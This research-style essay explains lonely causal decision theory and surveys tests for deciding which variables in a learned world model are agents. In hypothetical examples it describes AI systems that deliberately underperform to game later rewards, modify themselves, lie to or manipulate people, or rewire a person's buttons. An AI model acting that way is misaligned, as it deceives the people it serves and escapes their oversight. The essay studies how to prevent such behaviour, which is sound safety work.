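# Keeping agent labels stable when an AI system learns and revises its world model

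## Why a decision rule may need to know which variables are agents

An AI system that plans ahead needs a model of the world to predict what each of its possible actions would lead to. In any rich environment, the system has to learn this model from data and keep revising it as more data come in. Some proposals for safe AI require the system to treat agents (people, other AI systems, its own future self) differently from everything else in the model when it plans, for instance by planning as if it had no influence on their choices. To follow such a rule, the system needs a way to identify which parts of its model represent agents. *Agent labels* mark these parts. It is difficult to keep the labels on the right parts as the model changes.

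### Causal models and causal decision theory

A *causal model* consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly influence which others, and rules that give each variable's value from the values of its parents (the variables whose arrows point into it). For example, a delivery robot in front of a closed door, with a person standing nearby, can be modeled with four variables. *Robot* is whether the robot asks the person for help, pushes the door, or waits. *Person* is whether the person opens the door. *Door* is whether the door ends up open, and *Payoff* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. An arrow runs from *Robot* to *Person* because people respond to requests, and another runs directly from *Robot* to *Door* because pushing sometimes works. The other two arrows run from *Person* to *Door* and from *Door* to *Payoff*.

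*Robot* and *Person* are *decision nodes*, variables that stand for an agent's choice, but *Door* is not. If the robot uses this causal model to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions, then the model is the robot's *world model*. There are other kinds of world model, such as a neural network that predicts the next camera image, but the rule discussed below deletes arrows, so it applies only to models that have them.

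Causal decision theory (CDT) is the standard way to choose an action with such a model. The system sets its own decision node to each available action in turn, follows the arrows forward to see what changes, and picks the action with the best expected result. Suppose the person opens the door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.1 otherwise, and a push works 30% of the time. A CDT robot then asks, because the door ends up open with probability 0.9 if it asks, 0.37 if it pushes (the person may still open it unasked), and 0.1 if it waits.

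This calculation doesn't use the fact that *Person* is an agent. CDT treats the person as one more mechanism between the robot and the door, so it would recommend a lie if that worked better than a polite request.

### Lonely CDT

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes a modification of causal decision theory (CDT) called "lonely" CDT, or LCDT. A system that follows LCDT chooses as if its action could not influence any other labelled decision node, including the nodes that stand for its own later choices.

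Starting from the full causal model, the system finds every path of arrows from its present decision to another agent's decision node and deletes the last arrow on each path, the one that enters that node. This deletion is called the *cut*. In the door example, the path from *Robot* to *Person* is a single arrow, so the system deletes it. If the robot had displayed its request on a screen, the path would have run from *Robot* to *Screen* to *Person*, and the system would delete only the arrow from *Screen* to *Person*. The robot could still predict what its screen would show, but it would plan as if nobody's behaviour depended on the display.

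The cut leaves a gap, since the rule for *Person* still calls for a value of *Robot*. Shimi and Hubinger fill it with a fixed prior, a probability distribution over the system's own action that does not move when the system considers one action or another. Averaging over this prior gives the other agent's node a distribution of its own:

Pr(*Person* opens) = the sum, over each action *a*, of prior(*a*) × Pr(*Person* opens, given *a*).

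With a prior that gives each of the robot's three actions probability one third, the person in the edited model opens the door with probability (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37, whatever the robot does. The system then chooses as CDT would on that model. Asking and waiting each give a probability of about 0.37 that the door opens. Pushing adds its own chance of success, which raises the probability to about 0.56, so the LCDT robot pushes.

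It is unclear where the prior should come from, as Shimi and Hubinger admit, but they argue that the choice of prior makes no difference in the problems they study. The choice can matter only when the system influences some later variable by a route with no agent on it, and another agent downstream of the system influences the same variable. The door is such a variable. If pushing lowered the robot's payoff by 0.1, the robot would push under the even prior, but not under a prior that made asking almost certain, because it would then expect the person to open the door anyway.

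The system cuts the arrow from *Robot* to *Person* only when it makes a decision. Its world model keeps the arrow, and the system can go on learning how people respond to it. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger said that an LCDT agent should be aware that these causal chains exist but not care about them.

### What the cut buys

Shimi and Hubinger want to rule out deception, but they doubt that anyone can define it precisely enough to forbid it. They therefore look for a broader property that excludes deception along with some harmless behaviour, and settle on a kind of *myopia*, a failure to plan through certain consequences. Deceiving someone means acting now so that they will believe or do something later, so a system that assigns its action no influence on anyone's later choices has no reason to deceive anyone.

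One of the post's test problems, iterated imitation, shows the effect. A system plays *n* rounds in which it tries to take the same action as a person. In every round but the last, it knows which action the person will take and earns one unit of utility for matching. A match in the last round earns *R* units. If the system has failed to match in every earlier round, the person copies it in the last round, so a match is certain. Otherwise the person picks at random between two actions. If the system imitates honestly, it earns *n* − 1 units plus an average of *R*/2. If it deliberately fails every round before the last, it earns *R* for certain, which is better whenever *R* is more than 2(*n* − 1). The problem assumes that *R* is this large, so a CDT system fails those rounds on purpose.

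An LCDT system never imitates badly now to make imitation easier later, which is the behaviour that Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, wanted from a myopic imitator. In each round, the system cuts the arrows from its present action to its own later actions and to the person's. The person's last choice then has a fixed distribution, so the present action affects only the present reward, and the system matches. This result depends on labels for the system's own future actions as well as for the person.

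The same labels also remove a reason for the system to modify itself. If a system can rewrite the algorithm that will make its next decision, or its internal model of the people it is supposed to imitate, CDT will sometimes recommend doing so, because a simplified model of a person is easier to match. LCDT also cuts the causal arrows from the system's current decision to that algorithm and that model, so changing them has no expected benefit.

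LCDT does not ensure that a system's goals are good. When a commenter pointed out that an LCDT system might delete itself to free up disk space, Hubinger accepted the example. In his view, LCDT is meant to ensure that a system misbehaves after deployment only if it also misbehaves in training, where its developers can see the fault and correct it. Another commenter pointed out that a system could still change what a person's choice does. Suppose a person is about to press one of two buttons, and the system swaps the wiring behind them. No cut prevents this, because the swap doesn't affect which button the person chooses. The reply under the post was that the system would at least have no motive to hide the swap. That seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that people keep control of what happens.

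Shimi and Hubinger also tried weaker and stronger cuts. The weaker version lets influence pass through a single decision node before cutting, which brings back the deliberate failure in iterated imitation. The stronger version cuts the arrows between all pairs of decision nodes, so that no agent in the model influences any other, and the system can then no longer predict how people interact. Both variants need the same labels as the original.

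### What the cut costs

In the door example, asking is by far the robot's best option, but LCDT ranks it no higher than standing still. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge this drawback, saying that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a human to open a door for it.

Their other telling problem, approval by a human, has two versions. In both, the system chooses between two actions and receives 1 for the one the person wants and 0 for the other. In the first version, a comparison computes the score directly from the action. There is no decision node between the action and the score, so LCDT cuts nothing and the system picks the wanted action, as CDT would. In the second version, the person looks at the action and gives the score. The only path from action to score then runs through a node labelled as an agent, so the system cuts it and becomes indifferent between the two actions, even if it knows which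 one the person wants.

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher who has worked on related designs, explained in a comment on the post what this means for ordinary machine learning. If a human hands out the reward, an LCDT system ignores it, because every policy scores the same in the system's edited model. If the reward comes from a sensor or software that is not labelled as an agent in the model, the system may perform very well, and it also loses much of its incentive to manipulate bystanders.

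To avoid this drawback, Shimi and Hubinger suggest giving LCDT systems work that does not require influencing anyone. They mainly propose imitation, in which the system predicts what some person, or some idealised group of people consulting one another, would do, and outputs that. No arrow runs from the system's output to the people it imitates, so LCDT has no arrow to cut and does not limit the system. The discussion under the post did not settle whether a system can simulate people in detail without creating agents inside its own computation.

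### The assumption about labels

In the two approval problems, the system's action can lead to exactly the same score through a person or through a comparison. LCDT succeeds in one case and fails in the other only because the variable in the middle has an agent label in one of them. Similarly, in the door example, if *Person* loses its label and every probability stays the same, LCDT has nothing to cut and becomes CDT. The robot then asks, and lies if lying works better. If *Door* is labeled instead, no action seems to make any difference.

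Shimi and Hubinger assume that each problem in their post comes with an annotation saying which nodes are agents' decisions, and their diagrams draw the system's and the humans' decisions as the same red rectangles. LCDT depends on knowing which nodes are agents' decisions, and they write that "all its guarantees disappear if this condition is void." They give an example of how it could fail, in which a model represents a human as a set of interacting parts, none of which is an agent.

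Assuming that the agents are already labeled is harmless in a hand-drawn diagram with five nodes, but in a learned model, labeling them is most of the problem. Shimi and Hubinger ask how to ensure that a learned world model has its agents tagged and offer some tentative suggestions, but they leave the question open.

Holtman comments that the definition of LCDT does not specify where the initial causal model comes from, so it could be learned, hand-coded or a mixture of the two. The definition also does not specify how to identify the nodes that represent agents' decisions. In a somewhat opaque learned model, a single variable may stand for the state of a large part of the environment, including vases, conveyor belts and people. If that variable is labelled as an agent, the cut removes the system's influence on the conveyor belts as well as on the people, and a factory robot that plans as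 if it could not move a conveyor belt is not much use. If the variable is not labelled, the people have no protection. Holtman suggests splitting the variable to separate out the humans, but that requires a way to determine where to split it.

Holtman is less worried than Shimi and Hubinger about mistakes in identifying which nodes are agents. He thinks even imperfect identification would suppress some forms of manipulation, so LCDT could be useful with fairly opaque models. The two positions are compatible up to a point. If the robot's model labels only one of two people in a corridor as an agent, the robot has no incentive to manipulate that person, which is some benefit. But it can still manipulate the other person, and because it searches for the best available plan, it will do so whenever that helps.

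### When the model changes

Even if the labels are correct today, the world model keeps learning, and a decision rule like LCDT uses the current labels for each new decision. Most of this learning is harmless. If the robot learns that the person opens the door 80% of the time when asked, rather than 90%, one probability changes but the label on *Person* stays the same.

Other revisions change a world model's *ontology*, the set of variables and categories in which it describes the world, and not only its probabilities. Such a revision is an *ontology shift*. For example, a robot might stop using *Person* and start predicting the door from a dozen variables for posture, attention and muscle movement. Its predictions may well improve, but the variable labelled as an agent no longer exists, and the definition of LCDT doesn't determine which of the new variables, if any, should inherit the label.

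Agent labels raise three separate questions: what must be true of a variable for it to count as an agent's decision, whether the label survives when the system revises its model, and whether the designers, the training process, or the system itself supplies the label. Answering one does not settle the others. A designer could label every variable correctly at first, and the next large revision could still remove all the labels. Even a perfect definition of an agent's decision would be of little help to a system whose variables mix people with conveyor belts.

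## Tests for whether a variable is an agent's decision

A designer who wants to use LCDT with a learned model needs a test for which variables are agents' decisions. The two approval problems showed that the model's probabilities are not enough to identify these variables. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A *policy* is the rule that gives a system's action for each thing it might observe.

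A firm, for example, sets its price to maximise profit, and it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also produces a result that someone might want, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. In the door example, an experimenter could jam the door, tell the person, and then have the robot ask for help. If the person no longer tries the handle, their response to the request depended on what it would achieve. The door, by contrast, would swing the same way even if nobody gained anything from its being open.

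### Mechanism variables and the mouse

An ordinary causal model cannot represent this experiment, because the rule for each variable is fixed. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair every ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its parents. The mechanism variable of a decision node is the agent's policy. Mechanism variables can have arrows between them, and an arrow into a policy means that the policy responds to changes in another variable's mechanism.

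The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. *Choice* is whether the mouse tries to go left or right. *Position* is the square where it ends up. Because of some ice, the mouse goes where it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. *Reward* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. Arrows run from *Choice* to *Position* and from *Position* to *Reward*. The mechanism variable of *Position* sets *p*, and that of *Reward* sets *q*.

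If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3, so it goes right. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. The same happens if the experimenter changes only *p*, to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slides away from the square it chose. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse goes right again. Right is the better choice when *p* and *q* are both above 0.5 or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other below. If either equals 0.5, the choice makes no difference.

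The mouse's policy therefore responds to both *p* and *q*, so the model has an arrow from each of their mechanism variables to the policy.

All this depends on the mouse knowing what has changed. Kenton and colleagues imagine an experimenter who repeatedly puts the mouse in the grid and lets it learn from earlier rounds. A change to a mechanism lasts through every round, so the mouse can adapt to it, and the experimenter observes the new policy once the mouse's behaviour has settled. An intervention that moves the mouse to another square in a single round changes *Position* but not the mechanism behind it, and the mouse has no chance to adapt.

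### Terminal edges and the two algorithms

The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, but the ice matters to the mouse only because it affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two with a further test. They call an arrow from the mechanism of one variable, *W*, to the mechanism of another, *V*, a *terminal edge* if it passes two checks:

- The mechanism of *V* still responds to the mechanism of *W* when the variables directly downstream of *W* have stopped depending on *W*.
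- The mechanism of *V* stops responding when the variables directly downstream of *V* have stopped depending on *V*.

An arrow that passes the first check shows that *W* matters for its own sake, not only for what it leads to. The second check establishes that *V* adapts because of its effects.

In the mouse example, setting *q* to 0.5 makes the cheese equally likely to be in either square, so *Reward* no longer depends on *Position*. The mouse then has no reason to adapt when the experimenter varies *p*, so the arrow from the mechanism of *Position* fails the first check and is not terminal. The arrow from the mechanism of *Reward* passes the first check automatically because *Reward* has nothing downstream of it. For the second check, the experimenter sets *p* to 0.5, which makes *Position* independent of *Choice*. The mouse then stops responding to *q*, so the arrow from the mechanism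 of *Reward* is terminal.

Two algorithms turn these checks into labels. Algorithm 1 takes each pair of variables, ordinary or mechanism, holds all the others fixed, and varies one of the pair. If the distribution of the other changes under any setting, the algorithm draws an arrow. It then applies the two checks to every arrow between mechanisms. Algorithm 2 uses the finished graph to label each variable. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism, and a chance variable otherwise. In the mouse example, *Choice* is a decision, *Reward* is a utility and *Position* is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent.

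LCDT requires a list of decisions but not the utilities, because it cuts the arrows into a person's decision whatever the person wants. A labelling procedure for LCDT could therefore make many mistakes about people's goals and still be good enough, as long as it finds their decisions.

### The assumptions behind the labels

Before anyone can run the algorithms, someone has to choose the variables, say which of them are mechanisms, and supply a way to measure and set each one. Kenton and colleagues then prove that the algorithms recover the true decisions, utilities and agents if five assumptions hold:

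1. Each agent's decisions lead to its own utilities and form a single connected group with them, and no two agents share a utility.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent responds with the policy that is best for it, given what the others do.
3. An agent with several equally good policies always prefers them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal edges enter.
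5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

Kenton and colleagues consider the assumption about separate utilities the most restrictive, and they give two cases that violate it. One is an assistance game, in which a robot learns what a person wants by watching them and helps them get it. Because the robot and the person share a utility, the algorithms find all the decisions but assign them to a single agent. This mistake matters little for LCDT, which cuts the arrows into every other decision node regardless of whose it is.

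In the other case, an agent's choice affects only someone else's payoff. Suppose a shop decides whether to replace faulty goods, at no cost to itself, and customers who know its policy decide whether to buy there. A generous policy benefits the shop by attracting customers. But when the algorithms test the shop's choice, they hold the customers' policy fixed. The choice then doesn't affect the shop's earnings, so the algorithms label it a chance variable. An LCDT system with these labels would be free to manipulate the shop.

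The proof relies heavily on the assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. This excludes any variable that adapts as a decision does but isn't one. The theorem therefore shows only that the procedure recovers the right labels when no such variables exist.

People don't always respond in the best way, and they sometimes change their behaviour for no reason. The algorithms can still find a decision under weaker conditions. The model has to include either the agent's utility or a variable on the path to it, and this variable has to matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some available intervention also has to change the agent's best policy in a way that the agent can respond to. These weaker conditions don't protect against false positives.

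The assumption about interventions is the one most likely to fail for a learned world model. An experimenter can rewire almost anything in a software simulation, but nobody can make a real person's tiredness or a real crowd's mood depend on its causes in an arbitrary way and then make sure that everyone concerned knows about it. The system could run the experiments inside its own world model, but the results would be predictions about situations unlike any in its data. Many models could not produce these predictions at all. If the robot has learned only how often the person opens the door when asked and when not asked, those frequencies are fixed in the model and do not depend on whether the door is jammed. The algorithms would therefore find no arrow into the person's policy and would label the person a chance variable.

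### Thermostats and policies that no longer learn

A thermostat turns on the heater when a room gets too cold. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. It doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. However, if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so this larger system is an agent.

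Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts a policy until it earns a high reward. Once the policy is frozen after training, it generally won't change if its actions start to have different effects, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They see the need to consider the creation process as an insight, since simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

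For LCDT, this choice affects what the system may plan to influence. If the robot's model has a variable for only the next action of another machine with a frozen policy, that variable gets no label, and the robot can plan to trick the machine whenever this is useful. If the variable also covers the machine's retraining, it gets a label. The test does not determine how much of the creation process to include. A robot that labels the door because someone designed it can no longer plan to push it open.

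A current language model is harder to classify. Even with fixed weights, it can read in its instructions that someone has rewired the heater and change its output accordingly. It is less clear that its policy changes, because one can also describe the model as following a single fixed policy that takes the instructions as input. The same question arises for people. Kenton and colleagues consider humans the clearest example of agents, partly because it is so easy to tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed, but what someone tells a person is also an input. In both cases, the answer depends on whether the modeller treats the message as an observation or as a change to a mechanism.

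### Agent or device

An older test does without interventions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of explaining a system. One can explain it mechanically, or one can treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. In their version, a *device* model describes the system by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* model describes it by a goal that it pursues more or less well. The test then compares how well the two kinds of model explain what the system did. With equal prior probability for each kind, Bayes' rule gives:

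Pr(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

*A* is the prior-weighted sum of the probabilities that the agent models assign to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the same sum for the device models.

Orseau and colleagues try this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depends on the type of cell in front of the triangle and its last move. With 24 such combinations and four possible moves, there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. In the agent models, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some probability of a wrong move at each step. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, its path is about 940 times as probable under the agent models as under the device models. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, the device models are favoured by an even larger factor. A path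 that takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, instead of the minimum 36, still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would probably miss it. For 100 random moves, the test gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device.

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to another. The test classifies the triangle as an agent only if the agent models allow goals to change; otherwise, the device models explain the path better. An AI system whose world model included only agents with fixed goals could therefore stop labeling a person as an agent when they change their mind.

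The test requires someone to pick out the system and its inputs and outputs beforehand, and to supply a model of its environment, a set of possible goals and the prior probabilities. The priors can greatly affect the result. If the device models include every possible program, with shorter programs given more weight, some of these programs are themselves planners that pursue goals. The device explanation can then be worse than the agent explanation by at most the penalty for the length of a planner's description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time, which weakens this effect.

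Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, they read the test as classing a system as an agent when its goal allows a shorter description of its behaviour, but if the system only decides between two options, the description is already about as short as it can be. This is a serious problem for labelling decision nodes, since many will be like *Person*, who either opens the door or does not. Second, the test is based only on what the system actually does, so it may classify something as an agent because it happens to be optimal, like the rock in the pipe. The rock may not be the best example, since "it stays where it is" is a very short device model, and the objection has more force when the device model is long.

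A mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go-playing program that proposes moves, consists mostly of a huge list of weights, whereas saying that it is trying to win takes only a few words. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it, even when it plays without searching ahead. Under the causal test, a frozen network like this would generally not be an agent, because it would keep making the same moves if the rules for winning changed. The two tests also give different results for the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues put it "on the knife edge", because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

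Neither verdict is wrong by the standard of its own test. For LCDT, the test should pick out the things a system could gain by deceiving. A system can deceive a frozen Go program by setting a trap on the board, which supports the more generous test. But it can also "deceive" a thermostat with a candle, and few people would want a robot to label the thermostat an agent and so plan as if it had no influence on the heating.

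### A degree of goal-directedness

Both tests are meant to sort things into two classes, although Orseau and colleagues express their uncertainty as a probability. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A variable's MEG with respect to a utility function reflects how well the hypothesis that it optimises that function predicts its behaviour.

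To compute it, one first picks a candidate decision and a utility function. For every level of expected utility that the system could achieve, one then finds the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a range of models of an agent with that goal, from clumsy to perfect, without further assumptions about how the agent behaves. For a single decision, these policies have a simple form, in which the probability of each action is proportional to

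exp(*β* × expected utility of the action).

The number *β* sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random. The test uses the *β* that best predicts the actual behaviour. The score is the average log probability that the policy with this *β* assigns to the actions taken, minus the same average for a uniformly random policy.

MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse, but theirs can see which side the cheese is on, and there is no ice. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a random guess, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that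 always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

If the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. In experiments on a small grid with a cliff and a goal square, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell towards zero as they made the policy more random. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score, measured against the known reward, fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score with an unknown goal stayed between about 32 and 35, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so still looked strongly directed towards those.

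MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the causal test because Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without separate mechanism variables, but the causal algorithms find an agent only in the version that has them. MEG gives the same answer for both versions. It is also much easier to compute and doesn't require some variables to already represent utilities.

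MEG requires someone to choose the candidate decision and the variables that its goal might concern. It also requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of past behaviour are not enough. Because MEG scores behaviour in the situations that actually occur, two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions, as the causal test does, might separate true goals from those that merely fit the observed behaviour.

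LCDT needs a yes or no for each variable, so a designer who used MEG would have to set a threshold. A threshold on the raw score is awkward because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. A trivial controller that makes thousands of choices can score far higher than a person who makes one. A threshold on the share of the maximum avoids this problem, but a thermostat that always makes the uniquely best choice for keeping a room near its target temperature still gets the highest possible score, while a person who is unsure what to do gets a low one.

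Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the grid, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, wandering at random is as good as any other policy, so behaviour cannot reveal whether the mouse has a goal. MEG is zero whenever all policies do equally well. This seems a reasonable way to report missing evidence, but it could lead a designer to remove the agent label from someone who is temporarily powerless. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that it is often unclear which goal a system has. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. This makes goals hard to measure, but it is less of a problem for LCDT, which requires only knowing that the mouse is deciding.

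The example with two mice is more relevant. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the calculation requires a model of each mouse's reasoning about the other, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. LCDT most needs labels for the variables of people who respond to one another and to the system, which is the setting where the measure is hardest to compute.

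### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has proposed many more criteria for agency, but few would label a variable in a causal model. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition and builds a three-part notion of "functional agency" on it. In its wording, the system would adapt if it were aware that its decisions influenced the world differently. This makes the role of knowledge explicit and fits the mouse, which has to learn about the ice before it can respond.

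Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Everitt and colleagues that separates having a goal from being able to reach it. The experimenter first estimates what a system can do in controlled environments, then works out the best performance possible with those abilities and compares it with what the system actually does on a task. This addresses a weakness of purely behavioural tests, in which incompetence can look like indifference. But the experimenter has to choose the task and test the system's abilities separately, which is feasible for a language model and much less so for a passer-by in a robot's world model.

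*From Prediction to Self* (2026) uses a weaker notion of agency, in which a system has agency if its actions measurably affect what it observes. The experiments compare small neural systems whose actions depend on their internal state with controls whose actions are random noise with matching statistics. The experimenters also hide the system's actions from the part that predicts its observations, while the actions continue to have their effects. If prediction errors rise, the system was relying on real consequences of its actions. This test requires access to the system's internals, and it doesn't establish that the system would act differently if the consequences changed, which is what the causal test checks.

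Other proposals assess whole AI systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes the Functional Intentionality Test of Chiappetta and Mahari, which draws on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. It scores a system on purpose, foresight, volition and commitment over time, partly by checking whether its goals stay the same when someone tries to redirect it over several turns. The scores are meant as thresholds for managing risk. The test requires a separate system that an evaluator can question, so it could help decide whether a particular chatbot should be labelled an agent, but not which of a thousand learned variables represents the chatbot.

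*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to relying on behaviour at all, because very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. It instead proposes a condition on how a system processes information. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so it could remove false labels but not confirm correct ones. As the paper notes, it would also be hard to apply where the boundary between a system and its environment is unclear.

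None of these has become the standard definition. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, treats agency as a matter of degree and says that goals and beliefs still lack precise definitions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether even a thermostat has agency depends on the reference frame used to describe it, so a better definition would not be enough by itself.

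## Why the answer depends on the variables chosen

Every test described so far starts from a set of variables that someone has already chosen. With a different set, the same test can assign the agent labels differently, even though nothing in the world has changed. An agent's *frame* is the choice of variables and boundaries relative to which it counts as an agent.

### One agent or two

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with an *actor-critic* system, a common two-part design in reinforcement learning. The critic gives each available action a score, which estimates how much reward the action would bring. The actor uses these scores to choose an action. The action changes the state of the environment, and the state determines the reward. In their model, the actor's only goal is to take the action with the highest score, and the critic's only goal is for its score to match the actual reward,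 so its utility is −(reward − score)².

Suppose the critic has learned that going left brings a reward of 0.8 and going right brings 0.3, so the actor goes left. An experimenter then swaps the two rewards. If the experimenter holds the critic's policy fixed, the actor keeps going left, because the scores have not changed. If the experimenter holds the actor's policy fixed, the critic still revises its scores, because they no longer match the rewards. The algorithms identify two decisions, the scores and the action, and count two agents because each decision serves a different utility.

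A coarser model keeps only the action, the state and the reward. In this model, the critic is part of whatever sets the action, so it can't be held fixed separately. When the rewards are swapped, the system as a whole learns to go right, so there is a single agent that acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues call this model accurate too, though less detailed.

Although the labels depend on the variables chosen, a label can still be wrong once those variables are fixed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that one could reasonably draw the detailed model with the critic as the only agent. An analyst who trusted that drawing would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. Running the algorithms on the same variables shows that the actor's choice is also a decision.

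In a comment on the post announcing Kenton and colleagues' paper, one of them guessed, without results to support it, that if a detailed model contains an agent, a coarser one usually will too, but that the number of agents and the variables with labels could change. The paper warns that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms find any agents. Even if the guess is right, it is of limited help for LCDT, because applying LCDT requires knowing which arrows to cut.

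### When a variable is missing

Leaving out a variable can also move a label from one thing to another. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint influences the finished thermometer, which influences whether the reading is correct. The labels depend on which of these three variables the modeller includes:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility | Chance variable |
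|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness | Thermometer |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness | None |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer | None |

If all three are in the model, a change in the temperature scale leads the designer to draw a different blueprint. If the blueprint is left out, the same change leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer gets the decision label. The two results don't contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the two models. In the full model, it determines how a blueprint becomes a thermometer. In the smaller model, it determines what kind of thermometer is made, so it includes the designer's choice.

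In general, if a model leaves out a decision, the agent label passes to the variables directly downstream. Suppose the delivery robot's camera shows only the door handle, so its model has variables for the robot, the handle and the door but none for the person. People who know that the door is jammed don't turn the handle, so the handle's mechanism adapts to what turning it achieves, and the handle gets the agent label. An LCDT robot would then plan as if it could not turn the handle itself.

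A label can also disappear when the model leaves out everything the agent cares about. If someone who studies animal tracks models only the mouse's choice and the footprints it leaves, changing how footprints form doesn't affect where the mouse goes, so the algorithms don't label the mouse's choice a decision.

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables so that the values of each one cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable rules out a value of another. These conditions exclude some bad models, but all three thermometer models seem to meet them.

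### A world made of cells

A learned model may have no variable that could sensibly be labelled an agent. One reader of *Discovering Agents* imagined a world like the video game Minecraft, described as a grid in which each variable is the colour of one location. Agents move around the grid, so no single location is an agent. The reader guessed that the paper's algorithms would label every location as an agent.

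The guess is plausible for any location an agent might want to enter. Suppose a model describes the mouse's three squares only by their colours, and a square turns grey when the mouse is in it. The mouse goes where it expects to find cheese, so the rule for the right-hand square's colour adapts when the cheese moves. If that colour stopped affecting whether the mouse got the cheese, the rule would stop adapting. The right-hand square therefore passes both checks for a decision, and so does the left-hand one. It is less clear that anyone could run this experiment, because the algorithms hold the rules for all the other squares fixed, and it is hard to fix the left-hand square's rule without also fixing what the mouse does.

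An LCDT system with these labels would plan as if it could not change any square where an agent might go, so it could plan to do very little. The label belongs on a variable such as the mouse's next move, which is a function of many squares. The algorithms work only with the variables they receive, so they cannot discover this function. Anyone who finds it must also work out what setting the new variable would do to the squares, because there are many ways to recolour a grid so that the mouse "has moved right", and some would leave part of the mouse in its old position.

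### Ordinary variables and mechanisms

People who agree on the variables may still disagree about which of them are mechanisms. Roman Leventov raised this objection in a comment under the announcement by Kenton and colleagues. He argued that, mathematically, a variable is ordinary only because the modeller drew it in the ordinary graph. He also thought the paper was inconsistent. It criticises earlier work for drawing a policy as an ordinary variable, but its own content-recommendation example does the same with the system's model of a user, which Leventov considers a mechanism.

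Leventov's version of the actor-critic example shows that the choice of variables matters. It puts both the critic's estimates and the actor's way of choosing into the mechanism behind the action, and so has one agent. The coarser model described above also has one agent, but that is because it leaves out the critic.

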